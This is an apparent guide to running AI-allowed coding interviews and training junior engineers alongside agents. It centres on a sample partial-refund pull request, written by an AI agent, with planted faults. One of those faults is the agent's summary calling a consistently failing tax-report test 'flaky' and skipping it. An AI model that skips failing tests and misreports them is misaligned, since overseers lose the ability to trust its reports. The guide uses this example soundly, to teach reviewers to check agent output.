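Hume didn't want Anthropic to ban AI. He also rejected requiring candidates to do much better than Claude alone, because people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem. A candidate would therefore always be behind the model and might do best to watch it work.

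Hume first tried a new problem based on some of the hardest work he had done at the company. Opus 4.5 failed at first, but solved it when he allowed it to think for longer. Many engineers had faced similar problems, so the model had probably learned solutions to them in training. The puzzles in the third version therefore use a tiny programming language, odd enough that the model's training should be of little help. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work. Hume regrets the loss of realism, and it matters because an employer that uses strange puzzles has to assume that people who are good at them are also good at the job.

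Most employers don't need to go that far, because they aren't trying to find the few engineers who can outperform a model at a narrow technical task. They can keep the work realistic and require candidates to set priorities, deal with missing facts and check their work.

### A 60-minute task in full

The following task combines a review with some repairs, and suits an engineer who will direct agents on a product. The company is an online shop. The interviewer reads this brief aloud and leaves a copy on the screen:

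> Our support staff can refund a whole order but not part of one. An AI agent wrote this pull request to add partial refunds. Decide whether we can release it. Fix the most important problems and tell me about any you leave. I'm the product manager, so ask me whatever you like.

**The code.** The project has about 800 lines of Python in a dozen files, 42 tests, a short guide to the system, the payment company's instructions and 300 invented orders. The pull request changes 150 lines. The agent's summary reports that all tests pass except one "flaky" test, meaning one that fails at random, which it skipped. This is the central function:

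```python
def refund(order_id, typed_amount, user):
    if not user.logged_in:
        raise Forbidden()
    order = orders.get(order_id)
    amount = to_cents(typed_amount)
    if not 0 < amount <= order.total:
        raise InvalidAmount()
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            payments.send_refund(order.payment_id, amount)
            break
        except Timeout:
            pass  # no answer, so try again
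    else:
        raise RefundFailed()
    refunds.save(order_id, amount)
```

The pull request contains six planted faults. Its code checks the user and the amount, sends a refund request to the payment company, and tries up to three times if it gets no response.

| Planted fault | Kind | What goes wrong | Where a candidate can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code checks that the user is logged in, but not that they work in support | Permission | Customers can give themselves refunds | In the function |
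| The limit ignores earlier refunds | Logic | Two $60 refunds on a $100 order both go through | In the function |
| A repeated request carries no reference number | Failure handling | If the first request worked but the answer got lost, the customer gets the money twice | In the function and the payment company's instructions |
| The code multiplies every amount by 100 to get cents, but yen have no cents | Data | A refund of 50 yen becomes 5,000 | In the sample orders, nine of which are in yen |
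| The "flaky" test fails every time, because the monthly tax report can't see the new refunds | Weakened test | The shop pays tax on money it has returned | By running the skipped test |
| Money from a gift card goes back to the customer's bank card | Unstated requirement | Customers can turn gift cards into cash, which the finance team forbids | The orders show gift cards, but only the interviewer knows the rule |

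The task also includes a decoy, a one-day delay before the shop emails the customer about a refund. The delay looks like a bug, but the guide explains that customers used to complain when the email arrived before the money. Candidates who remove the delay have probably accepted an AI suggestion without checking it.

Every candidate uses the same coding agent, with its full capabilities and access to all the files. Candidates can run anything and look things up online. A few days before the interview, they get the same setup to practise with on a different project. They know that the employer will keep a record of the interview session.

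The interviewer goes over the brief and the files in the first five minutes of the hour. The candidate then has seven minutes to read the central function without AI and predict what it will do with a particular order. They work with the agent from minute 12 to minute 45. At minute 35, the interviewer adds that one customer, who paid by card in dollars, must get $30 back today. A sensible candidate may suggest making that refund by hand on the payment company's website and recording it, so that nobody has to rush the release, while a weaker one may start arguing that the pull request is good enough to release.

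**The questions.** For the last 15 minutes the agent is closed, and the interviewer asks everyone the same questions:

- Which fault would have cost the shop most, and how do you know your repair works?
- What did the agent suggest that you rejected, and why?
- What happens if the payment company sends the money but we never get its answer?
- The shop will soon sell in Kuwait, whose currency divides into 1,000 parts rather than 100. What has to change?
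- What haven't you checked?

The Kuwait question distinguishes candidates who understood the yen fault from those who only added an exception for yen. Every interviewer uses the same sheet of facts about the shop and explains the gift-card rule to any candidate who asks how gift cards work, even if the agent suggested asking.

### Piloting the task on models

Before giving the task to candidates, the employer should have an AI attempt it alone. The AI should be a full agent, because a chat assistant can make a task look much harder for AI than it is. When the World Bank tried an old take-home test on several tools, Copilot, which couldn't run code, scored 56% in one programming language and 49% in another, roughly the level of a median applicant. Agents that could open the data, run code and correct their errors scored between 77% and 81%. They lost marks largely because they skipped the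 careful data exploration that the graders wanted but the instructions didn't strictly require.

For the refund task, a reasonable pilot is five fresh runs with the interview's own agent and five with the strongest other agent available. Each run gets the brief, the files and 33 minutes, the same time a candidate would have. The pilot should then include a few runs with more thinking time and a few in which someone tells the agent it has missed something. Both changed the result at Anthropic, and any candidate can tell the agent to keep looking. An agent that asks about gift cards should be counted as having found the fault, because a candidate would only have to pass the question on.

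Suppose the agent finds the permission, limit and repeated-payment faults in all five runs, the yen fault in three, the skipped test in two, and the gift-card rule in none, an average of four of the six faults per run. An interviewer learns almost nothing about a candidate from the three it always finds, so it makes sense to keep one as an easy start and replace the other two with faults that depend on the data or the business. Faults the agent finds only sometimes are useful because a careful candidate can find them reliably by checking.

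### Piloting it on engineers

Next, at least five competent engineers who haven't seen the task should take it under interview conditions, with the same agent. GitLab set a minimum of three pilot interviews for its new process. Three are enough to expose confusing instructions but too few to compare people with a model. Meta asked employees to volunteer for mock interviews, according to 404 Media's *Meta Is Going to Let Job Candidates Use AI During Coding Tests*.

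If the engineers also find about four faults, and their decisions and explanations are no better than the agent's, the task isn't measuring anything they add. If they find five or six and give better reasons for releasing or holding the change, the task probably is measuring what they add. Including one or two people who are new to programming also helps, because if they do as well as the experienced engineers, the task is too easy or the agent is doing it for them.

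Engineers in the pilot will find faults that nobody planted. In the refund code, for example, two support workers who refund the same order at the same time could both pass the check on the amount, even after someone fixes the limit. The employer can fix such faults or add them to the list, but the interviewers must know about them before a candidate brings one up. If most of the engineers run out of time, the employer should cut a fault rather than hurry people. GitLab rules out deliberately testing candidates with time pressure because interviews are already stressful enough.

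### When to retire it

The employer should repeat the model runs whenever a major model comes out, and at least every three months. The task needs replacing once an agent given only the brief reaches the pass mark in most runs, or once engineers with the agent no longer do better than the agent alone. The live questions may stay useful for longer, because candidates answer them without the agent.

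A task can also become useless once candidates have seen it. Meta reportedly uses only about nine problems, and King's site lists the ones that candidates report most often. An employer should search for its own brief online every month and watch for candidates who find the yen fault before opening the orders. It should also prepare a second version, with a different business rule and different faults, and pilot it in the same way before the first one leaks.

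## Scoring candidates and checking the score

After the refund task, the interviewer has a repaired pull request, the candidate's list of problems, a recording of the session and 15 minutes of answers. Two candidates can submit the same code even if one checked every repair and the other accepted whatever the agent wrote. Interviewers therefore have to base the score on what each candidate did, and agree on what earns a mark before the first interview.

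### A rubric with observable levels

A rubric lists the things markers should judge and describes each level of performance. Levels such as "shows good critical thinking" don't help much, because interviewers read them differently. A behaviorally anchored scale instead describes things a marker can see or hear. In *Toward AI-Augmented Technical Interviewing*, Rangari (2026) proposes 1-to-5 scales of this kind for interviews in which candidates use AI.

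The criteria don't have to be new. When Meta added AI to its coding interview, it went on judging problem exploration, coding, validation and communication, an engineering manager there said in a talk that LeadDev's *Think the technical interview is dead?* (2026) quotes. For the refund task, a rubric could look like this:

| What to judge | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Asks nothing about the shop and fixes problems in the order they turn up | Asks about the business after running into a problem | Asks early how customers pay, and repairs the costliest fault first |
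| Directing the agent | Pastes in the brief and waits | Names the relevant files and limits, but asks for everything at once | Sets small tasks and says what result would prove each one done |
| Checking | Relies on the agent's report that a repair works | Runs the tests and tries one ordinary refund | Runs the skipped test, and tries to break the repairs with a yen order and a second refund |
| Release decision | Approves the change, or rejects it without a reason | Holds the release and names a serious fault | Also finds another way to pay the waiting customer, and lists the faults that remain |
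| Explanation | Repeats the agent's wording and can't predict what a change would do | Explains their own repairs correctly | Also answers the Kuwait question and says what they haven't checked |

Levels 2 and 4 are for performances in between. Candidates earn no marks for speed or for the number or elegance of their prompts, so a candidate who reads a lot and asks the agent for little can still do very well.

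Adding up the five scores can hide a serious weakness. A candidate with four 4s and a 1 for checking gets 17 out of 25, but shouldn't be approving changes to a payment system. It is safer to require at least a 3 for both checking and explanation, whatever the total, and to use the pilot engineers' results to confirm that competent people meet that minimum.

### Two markers who don't confer

One marker conducts the interview, and the other scores the recording without seeing the candidate's résumé or the first marker's scores. Before they talk, each marker writes down a level for every criterion and the evidence for it, such as "ran the skipped test at minute 31". They then discuss any criterion on which they differ by two levels or more. The employer should keep the original scores alongside the agreed ones, so that it can see from the disagreements which parts of the rubric are vague.

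Raw agreement can overstate how consistently two markers score, because they will agree on some candidates by chance. Suppose each marker passes half of 20 candidates, and they agree on 16 of them. Their raw agreement is 80%, but they would agree on about half by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If kappa is much lower than this, the levels need rewriting or the markers need more practice.

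A second marker also makes the score more accurate. If 60% of the variation in one marker's scores reflects real differences between candidates, averaging two markers' scores raises that share to 75%, by the standard formula 2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60). This works only if the markers make independent mistakes, which they won't if the first has already told the second that the candidate was brilliant.

Romaniuk (2026) points out in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* that a good engineer isn't necessarily a good interviewer, just as someone who knows a subject isn't necessarily a good teacher. Romaniuk recommends that interviewers practise by independently scoring the same sample performances. The recordings of the pilot engineers are well suited to this, if those engineers agree to their use.

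### Reading the record of the session

Interview platforms now make it easy to see how a candidate worked. HackerRank's *AI Assistant in Interviews* describes a tool that lets interviewers watch in real time as candidates request help, review the output and apply suggestions. A record of these steps is most useful for finding where each fault first appeared and what the candidate did next.

One candidate finds the yen fault by noticing that some sample orders are in yen and asking the agent to test one. Another sees the fault in a list from the agent and runs a yen order to confirm it. Both have done what the job requires. A third copies the agent's list into the answer without checking any of it. All three may end up with the same repair, but the third gets no credit for checking.

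However, the record shows almost nothing when a candidate spends three minutes reading code, and a marker may mistake the reading for idleness. Like a take-home transcript, the record also misses any second assistant the candidate consults elsewhere.

### Counting the faults

The planted faults are a check on the markers' judgement. Suppose a candidate reports seven problems, four of which are planted faults: the missing permission check, the limit that ignores earlier refunds, the repeated payment and the yen. The other three are false alarms. The candidate thinks the loop always sends three refunds, that someone could refund zero dollars, and that the one-day email delay is a bug.

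- **Recall** is the share of the faults that the candidate found: 4 / 6 = 0.67.
- **Precision** is the share of the candidate's reports that were right: 4 / 7 = 0.57.

Markers need both recall and precision, because anyone can raise their recall by reporting everything. If a candidate hands in an assistant's list of fifteen possible problems that includes all six planted faults, recall is perfect but precision is 0.40. At work, somebody would have to investigate the other nine. If a candidate finds a genuine fault that nobody planted, markers should exclude it from both figures and credit it separately.

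The agent alone also averaged four faults in the example pilot, so a recall of 0.67 is no evidence that the candidate added anything. The score may also be partly luck. In that pilot the agent found the yen fault in three runs out of five and the skipped test in two. If the two detections are independent, chance alone would give the count a standard deviation of about 0.7 faults, even among candidates who only forwarded the brief.

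Six faults are too few for a precise estimate in any case. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample. For a proportion *p* out of *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For four out of six, this gives 0.60 ± 0.30, so in the long run the candidate could find anywhere from about three in ten such faults to nine in ten. The interval for five out of six is 0.44 to 0.97, so the difference between four and five shouldn't decide who gets the job. Four tasks of this size, with 16 of 24 faults found, would narrow the range to 0.47–0.82, but few candidates would agree to do that many. These ranges are rough because the formula treats the faults as a random sample of equally difficult ones, which they aren't.

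The number of faults a candidate found is more useful for catching mistakes in the rubric scores. If both markers gave a 5 for checking to a candidate who found only one fault, they should watch the recording again.

### What a score predicts

Even an accurate score is of little use unless it predicts how well people will do the job. Psychologists call this validity and usually express it as a correlation between scores and later ratings of performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the best current estimates. It puts validity at 0.42 for structured interviews, in which interviewers ask set questions and score the answers in a set way, and at 0.19 for unstructured ones. For work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job, the estimate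 is 0.33.

The interview figures combine two earlier reviews. In one, the average raw correlation was 0.36 for structured interviews and 0.13 for unstructured ones. Inconsistency in supervisors' ratings of performance lowers these correlations, and correcting for it raised them to 0.46 and 0.17.

A second correction is more controversial. Employers reject low scorers, so a study of the people they hired covers only part of the range of scores, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Older reviews applied a large correction for this to every study. Sackett and colleagues argue that it suits only studies in which employers had used the test to hire. In about 80% of studies, the researchers had tested people already in the job, who had been chosen in other ways. Partly for this reason, the new estimates are well below the old ones, which were 0.54 for work samples and 0.38 for unstructured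 interviews. Critics replied that the range can also be narrow in studies of current employees. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues accept that this is possible but consider the necessary conditions implausible for most studies.

The benefit to an employer depends on validity and on how selective it can be:

expected gain = validity × mean standard score of the people hired

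A standard score is the number of standard deviations by which someone beats the average applicant. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 10% have a mean standard score of 1.755. An employer that hires them after a structured interview can expect the average hire to perform 0.42 × 1.755 = 0.74 standard deviations better than the average applicant, or at about the 77th percentile of applicants. With an unstructured interview, the gain is 0.19 × 1.755 = 0.33 standard deviations, which puts the average hire at about the 63rd percentile. An employer that uses structured interviews but has to take half of its applicants gains only 0.34, about the same as one that hires the top 10% after unstructured interviews.

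This calculation compares the hires with a random choice from the same applicants. It assumes that performance rises in a straight line with the score, that the employer makes offers strictly from the top, and that nobody turns one down. The gain is smaller if an earlier stage has removed the people who would have scored badly, or if there are few candidates. The best of ten people has an expected standard score of 1.54 rather than 1.755, which reduces the gain from a structured interview to 0.65.

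Validity also varies widely around the average from one employer to another. The middle 80% of validities for structured interviews runs from 0.18 to 0.66, according to Sackett and colleagues, so the gain from hiring the top 10% could be from 0.32 to 1.16 standard deviations. At the low end, a structured interview is no better than an average unstructured one. Sackett and colleagues suspect that some of this variation comes from shortcuts in interview design, which is a good reason to spend time on the rubric and the markers' training.

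### Nobody seems to have measured AI-allowed interviews

No published study appears to give a validity figure for interviews in which candidates use AI. Rangari says that his framework is untested and that all its thresholds and weights are conjecture, and he proposes studies that could test it. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues were still waiting for a body of evidence on newer selection methods in general. The refund task is part work sample and part structured interview, so 0.33 to 0.42 is a reasonable first guess for its validity. But the research behind those figures predates coding agents. The validity could be lower because the agent contributes to the score, or higher if working with an agent is most of the job.

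Employers can collect their own evidence by keeping every candidate's scores and comparing them a year later with ratings from managers who haven't seen the scores. A precise estimate takes a lot of hires. If the correlation among 30 hires is 0.42, its 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.68, and with 100 hires it still runs from 0.24 to 0.57. The correlation will probably understate how well the scores predict performance, because everyone in the comparison scored well enough to get the job. Sackett and colleagues calculate that hiring the top half of applicants on a score cuts the spread of scores to about 60% of what it was among all applicants.

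A quicker method is to give the task to engineers who already work there and compare their scores with their existing ratings. These engineers know the business and aren't nervous about getting the job, so the result may not carry over to applicants. But if the company's best engineers score no higher than its weakest, the employer learns within a week that the task may not be a good test.

### When the same AI use looks different

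Candidates and interviewers may disagree about what good use of AI looks like. Researchers from Cornell University and Fujitsu Research of America had 16 software engineers take part in 12 simulated live coding interviews with AI assistants. LeadDev reports that the two sides had different ideas of productive AI use, and that the interviews did little to clear this up. Some candidates turned to the assistant quickly because they assumed speed counted, while the interviewer was judging whether they understood and could explain the code.

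Twelve simulations can't establish how common this is, but preventing it takes almost no effort. If candidates don't know how they will be scored, the interview partly tests whether they can guess. The employer can send them the five criteria in advance, without the task-specific levels, and say at the start that proving one repair works is worth more than making three.

Interviewers can't learn how much AI helps candidates by asking them, because engineers are poor judges of this. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial run for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, a random draw determined whether they could use AI. The developers forecast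 that AI would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They misjudged the overall effect even though they had recorded the time for each task themselves.

The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR calls this very weak evidence and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some also found it hard to report their time when they did other work while an agent ran.

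Self-reports have become more enthusiastic. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group for how much AI increased the value of their work. A candidate who claims a threefold speed-up may sincerely believe it, but the claim shouldn't earn any marks.

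### Whose work is it?

Some candidates use AI when the rules forbid it, or use a different assistant from the one provided. Built In reports that 20% of US workers in a study by Blind, an anonymous networking app for professionals, said they had secretly used AI during job interviews in 2025. Blind's users may not be typical, and not everyone admits to cheating. SHRM, a professional body for human resources, warns that some tools now display answers in an overlay that doesn't appear when the candidate shares their screen.

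HR Daily Advisor reports that in an experiment by the assessment company PDRI, interviewers could detect candidates who relied entirely on AI in live video interviews, partly from repeated buzzwords and vague answers. But the AI gave its best answers to technical questions, so its use is probably harder to detect in software interviews than in most others.

An interviewer's suspicion is also weak evidence against any one candidate. Suppose 20 out of 100 candidates secretly use AI, and an interviewer suspects 14 of them but also 8 of the 80 honest ones. More than a third of the suspicions, 8 of the 22, would be wrong. Rejecting people for glancing sideways or speaking too smoothly would therefore punish many honest candidates, including people who are nervous or well prepared.

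Romaniuk treats this as a problem of attribution, since a correct answer in a remote interview may no longer show who did the reasoning. He recommends that employers announce their policy on tools in advance and ask follow-up questions about the candidate's own decisions, rather than use harder trivia or covert surveillance. In the refund task, the interviewer might ask what would happen if someone moved the line that saves the refund above the loop. The answer is that the shop would record refunds it never paid. A candidate could get that answer from a hidden assistant too, so it is worth holding one short session in person, or under supervision, before making an offer.

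Adding more interview rounds instead would make an existing problem worse. Romaniuk surveyed 911 people through Reddit and LinkedIn about interviews since 2005. On average, they remembered live interviews growing from 1.3 hours and 2.5 rounds in 2005–2010 to 5.5 hours and 4.6 rounds in 2023–2026. These figures rely on memory, and some respondents may have been describing years before they entered the profession. The survey's measure of how far interviews differ from real work is even weaker, because each respondent gave the same answer to all four of its questions for any given period. Romaniuk also classified 945 practice questions and judged that 80.5% tested knowledge engineers use routinely or often. He suggests the problem is less that questions are irrelevant than that employers ask so many relevant ones that the interview covers more than the job does.

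### Unequal tools and practice

Giving every candidate the same agent and a chance to practise with it removes much of the unfairness. Employers should also check that the setup works with screen readers and other assistive tools, and let anyone whose agent stops working try again on a different task.

The same agent may still mention the skipped test to one candidate and not to another. Markers can reduce the effect of luck by giving less weight to faults that the agent volunteered and more to what the candidate did about them. They should also watch out for polished writing. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that evaluators can come to prefer model-written text, and that employers shouldn't confuse polish with qualification. A candidate's blunt note that "yen refunds are 100 times too big" deserves as much credit as three polished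 paragraphs.

### Letting AI do the scoring

An employer with hundreds of recordings may want a model to mark them, but should first test whether the model responds to evidence or to style. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) describes a suitable design. The researchers had a model write nine answers to each of 60 interview scenarios, 540 in all. A third of the answers contained evidence of competence, a third contained evidence of poor practice, and a third lacked the evidence a marker would need to decide either way. Each type was written in standard, conversational and concise wording. A good scoring system should reach the same result for all three wordings and refer the case to a person when the evidence is missing.

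Those answers are synthetic, and the researchers don't treat their AI-assisted reference judgements as established truth. The experiment therefore can't show that any system recognizes good engineers. But an employer can use the same method by taking a pilot engineer's explanation, rewording it twice, then deleting the part about testing the repair. If the score changes with the wording, or stays the same after the deletion, the model isn't fit to mark candidates.

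There is better evidence for using AI elsewhere in the process. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* summarizes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which the AI condition led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. The main comparison covered 53,660 applications. Human recruiters still evaluated the candidates and decided whom to hire, so the result doesn't support automated scoring. For the refund task, a sensible compromise is to have a model find when each fault first comes up in the recording and have the two markers assign the levels.

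### What the law requires

The laws below apply to AI that judges candidates, not to coding agents that candidates use. They therefore do not apply to an employer who has people mark the refund task, but they may apply if a model scores the recording.

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk. Employers that use one must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell candidates about it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for recruitment tools, so employers should check the date in the current text of the Act. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has also banned employers from using AI to infer emotions from people's faces or voices at work. The Commission's guidance extends this ban to recruitment,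 which makes it illegal in the EU to use a tool that marks candidates down for sounding nervous.

In the United States, the rules vary by state and city. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring. The law applies if, for example, a tool's score counts for more than any other criterion. The employer must have an independent bias audit less than a year old, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

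The audit compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity using an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Even moderate gaps in average scores can produce low ratios when few people pass. Sackett and colleagues list average gaps between white and Black candidates of 0.23 standard deviations for structured interviews and 0.67 for work samples. If scores are normally distributed and 10% of white candidates pass each test, about 6.5% of Black candidates pass the interview and 2.5% pass the work sample, giving impact ratios of 0.65 and 0.25. Employers that rely on human markers should also calculate this ratio for their interviews, because a rubric can disadvantage a group whether a person or a model applies it.

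## Training new engineers who work with AI

New engineers still have to learn the company's code, and will usually do so with an agent at hand. Engineers used to learn to recognize bad code by writing it, watching it fail and working out why. Newcomers get less of that practice when an agent writes the code, yet much of their job is to check the agent's work. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) calls this the "paradox of supervision", because supervising an agent takes the same coding skills that heavy use of the agent may weaken.

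### The skill-formation experiment

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less from a task when AI helps them. They ran the experiment at Anthropic with 52 people recruited online, mostly professional or freelance developers, and paid each $150. All of them used Python every week, but none had used Trio, a library (reusable code) that lets a Python program do several things at once.

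Half of the participants, chosen at random, got a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. It could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone had written instructions and web search. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, writing a timer that kept printing while other functions ran and retrieving records while handling any that were missing. Both groups then took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering Trio's concepts, reading code and debugging.

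The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance. But the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person in the AI group scored lower than about 77% of the other group.

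The gap in quiz scores between the two groups was widest on the debugging questions. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio. Shen and Tamkin think that people learned by fixing these errors. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores.

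The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how people had used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
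| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, ended by having it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33%. Participants chose their own approach, and those who already understood the subject may have asked better questions, so the gap doesn't show that a newcomer only has to ask good questions.

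More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, according to the paper, although Anthropic's summary describes them as "mostly junior". The experiment is therefore better evidence about engineers learning a new tool than about people learning the trade, although the group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. It also lasted only about an hour, and participants were told to work as fast as they could. The assistant was a chat model, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because agents leave people even less to do.

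### What Anthropic's engineers noticed

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Claude, so they still had to supervise most of it.

Several engineers who use Claude worried about losing their skills. One explained that when engineers debug a hard problem themselves, they learn how the system works by reading code and documentation, even when much of it turns out to be irrelevant. Claude goes straight to the problem, the engineer said, so they miss that learning. A senior engineer who had learned without AI thought that someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep improving. Some engineers occasionally do a task by hand that they know Claude could do, to keep up their skills.

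Newcomers may also lose contact with the people who would have taught them. One employee sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude rather than colleagues. A senior engineer was sad that juniors asked for help less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their teams worked together.

The interviews record the opinions of people who weren't anonymous, and nobody tested their skills. The interviews are most useful for explaining how skill might fade without anyone noticing.

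### Do other studies agree?

Two experiments with students support Shen and Tamkin's findings. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their files, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and more accurately but understood their own code much less well. When everyone then had to extend their game without an agent, the agent users did only slightly better, even though they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the chatbot did better on the extension.

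The other experiment, at the University of New South Wales, tested whether the difference lasted. *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that students wrote three short C programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs and the search group 69%. On a knowledge test immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. The gap remained two days later, when the scores were 39% and 52%, though the analysis covered only 55 students.

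The largest experiment found no such harm. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany. Some had a ChatGPT Pro account, and the rest had no internet access. AI raised scores by 26 to 44 percentage points, including 26 to 31 on tasks deliberately set beyond the apprentices' training. After each task, everyone answered four questions about it without AI. The AI group did no worse on these questions, and on several tasks it did better.

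The different comparison groups may explain why the results differ. In the two experiments on learning new material, people without AI could search the web and had a realistic chance of working things out. The apprentices had nothing to search, and AI made them more likely to submit any answer at all on the hardest tasks. Someone who gives up learns little, so AI may help learners who would otherwise be stuck but hurt those who would have learned by working through the problem. This is only a guess, but if it is right, a workplace may be closer to the first two experiments, because a newcomer without AI can still ask a colleague.

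*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten earlier studies of programming students. When students could use AI in the final test, those taught with it did much better than those taught without it, by 0.76 standard deviations. When they couldn't, the difference was −0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to 0.24. On average, learning with AI had no clear effect on what students could do alone, but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction.

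Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and retrying less. After ChatGPT came out, users who showed more of these signs improved more slowly, by about 6% of the average gain for each standard deviation increase in the signs. The link was smaller and not statistically significant among users who had qualified for elite contests that forbid AI. Yao's explanation is that some people use AI to help them practise while others have it do the work for them, and that only a test without AI can distinguish the two groups.

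Yao also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it outperformed those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. An employer should probably expect the same of new engineers, and try to find out early which of them are learning.

### A plan for the first 90 days

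Without a plan, new engineers may swing between relying on AI too much and cautiously avoiding it. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) summarizes research that found this pattern among junior developers and found that company policy affects it more than personal preference does. The plan below has five overlapping steps. The table's last column separates evidence from judgement, and all the quantities and dates are judgement.

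| Step | Purpose | Measure | Sign that it is failing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From day 1, learn the codebase with AI explanations and check them against the code | To understand the system well enough to notice a wrong answer | Share of predictions about the code that prove right | After a month, the newcomer has never caught a wrong or incomplete explanation | Some evidence for asking questions; judgement for checking the answers |
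| From week 2, do one small task a week without AI | To practise finding the cause of a fault | Hints needed from a colleague | The newcomer needs as many hints in week 10 as in week 3 | Evidence from short experiments |
| From the first merge, explain every change aloud | To keep code the newcomer doesn't understand out of the product | Share of "what if" questions answered correctly | The explanation repeats the agent's summary, or colleagues stop asking | Mostly judgement |
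| From week 3, review a change with planted faults every two weeks | To practise on errors whose answers are known | Recall and precision, added up over all the reviews | Recall stays flat, or rises only because the newcomer reports everything | Judgement |
| At days 30 and 60, consider wider permissions for the agent | To match independence to competence | Results of the other steps, and how often the team reverses the newcomer's changes | Permissions widen on the planned date whatever the results | Mostly judgement |

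**Learning the codebase.** In the online shop, the newcomer might ask the agent how a refund reaches the payment company and which lines of code support its answer. They then predict what the code will do with a particular order and run it to check. Five predictions a week are enough to show whether they are improving.

Setting the assistant to give hints rather than solutions helps new engineers learn. Yao cites an experiment in high school mathematics in which a standard ChatGPT interface raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades in exams taken without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without lowering exam grades. *AI Cosmos* (2026), a trial with 54 participants, found the largest learning gains with an assistant that withheld complete solutions and gave learners a workbench to run and debug their code. Some coding tools now include a learning mode.

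Faults that the team has already fixed make good exercises for working without AI, because the cause is known and no customer is waiting. The newcomer gets the old version of the code, a description of the failure and about two hours. A colleague should sit with them and give hints when they are stuck. Telling people not to use AI doesn't work well by itself. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning.

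The manager also has to expect less output that week. InfoQ's *How to Develop Software Engineering Skills in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that engineers have to slow down to develop skill, and that senior developers should coach juniors. A newcomer whose colleagues merge five times as much code will skip the exercise unless the manager keeps time free for it.

**Explaining changes.** Before each merge, the newcomer spends five minutes telling a colleague what the change does and why. The colleague asks one question that the agent's summary doesn't answer. For the discount-code repair, the colleague could ask what happens if two checkouts reach the database at the same moment. In Shopify's *Zero Experience, Infinite Leverage*, Farhan Thawar, the e-commerce company's head of engineering, writes that he expects people to be able to explain two or three layers below the one they work on. If there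 are too many changes to explain, the newcomer is merging too much.

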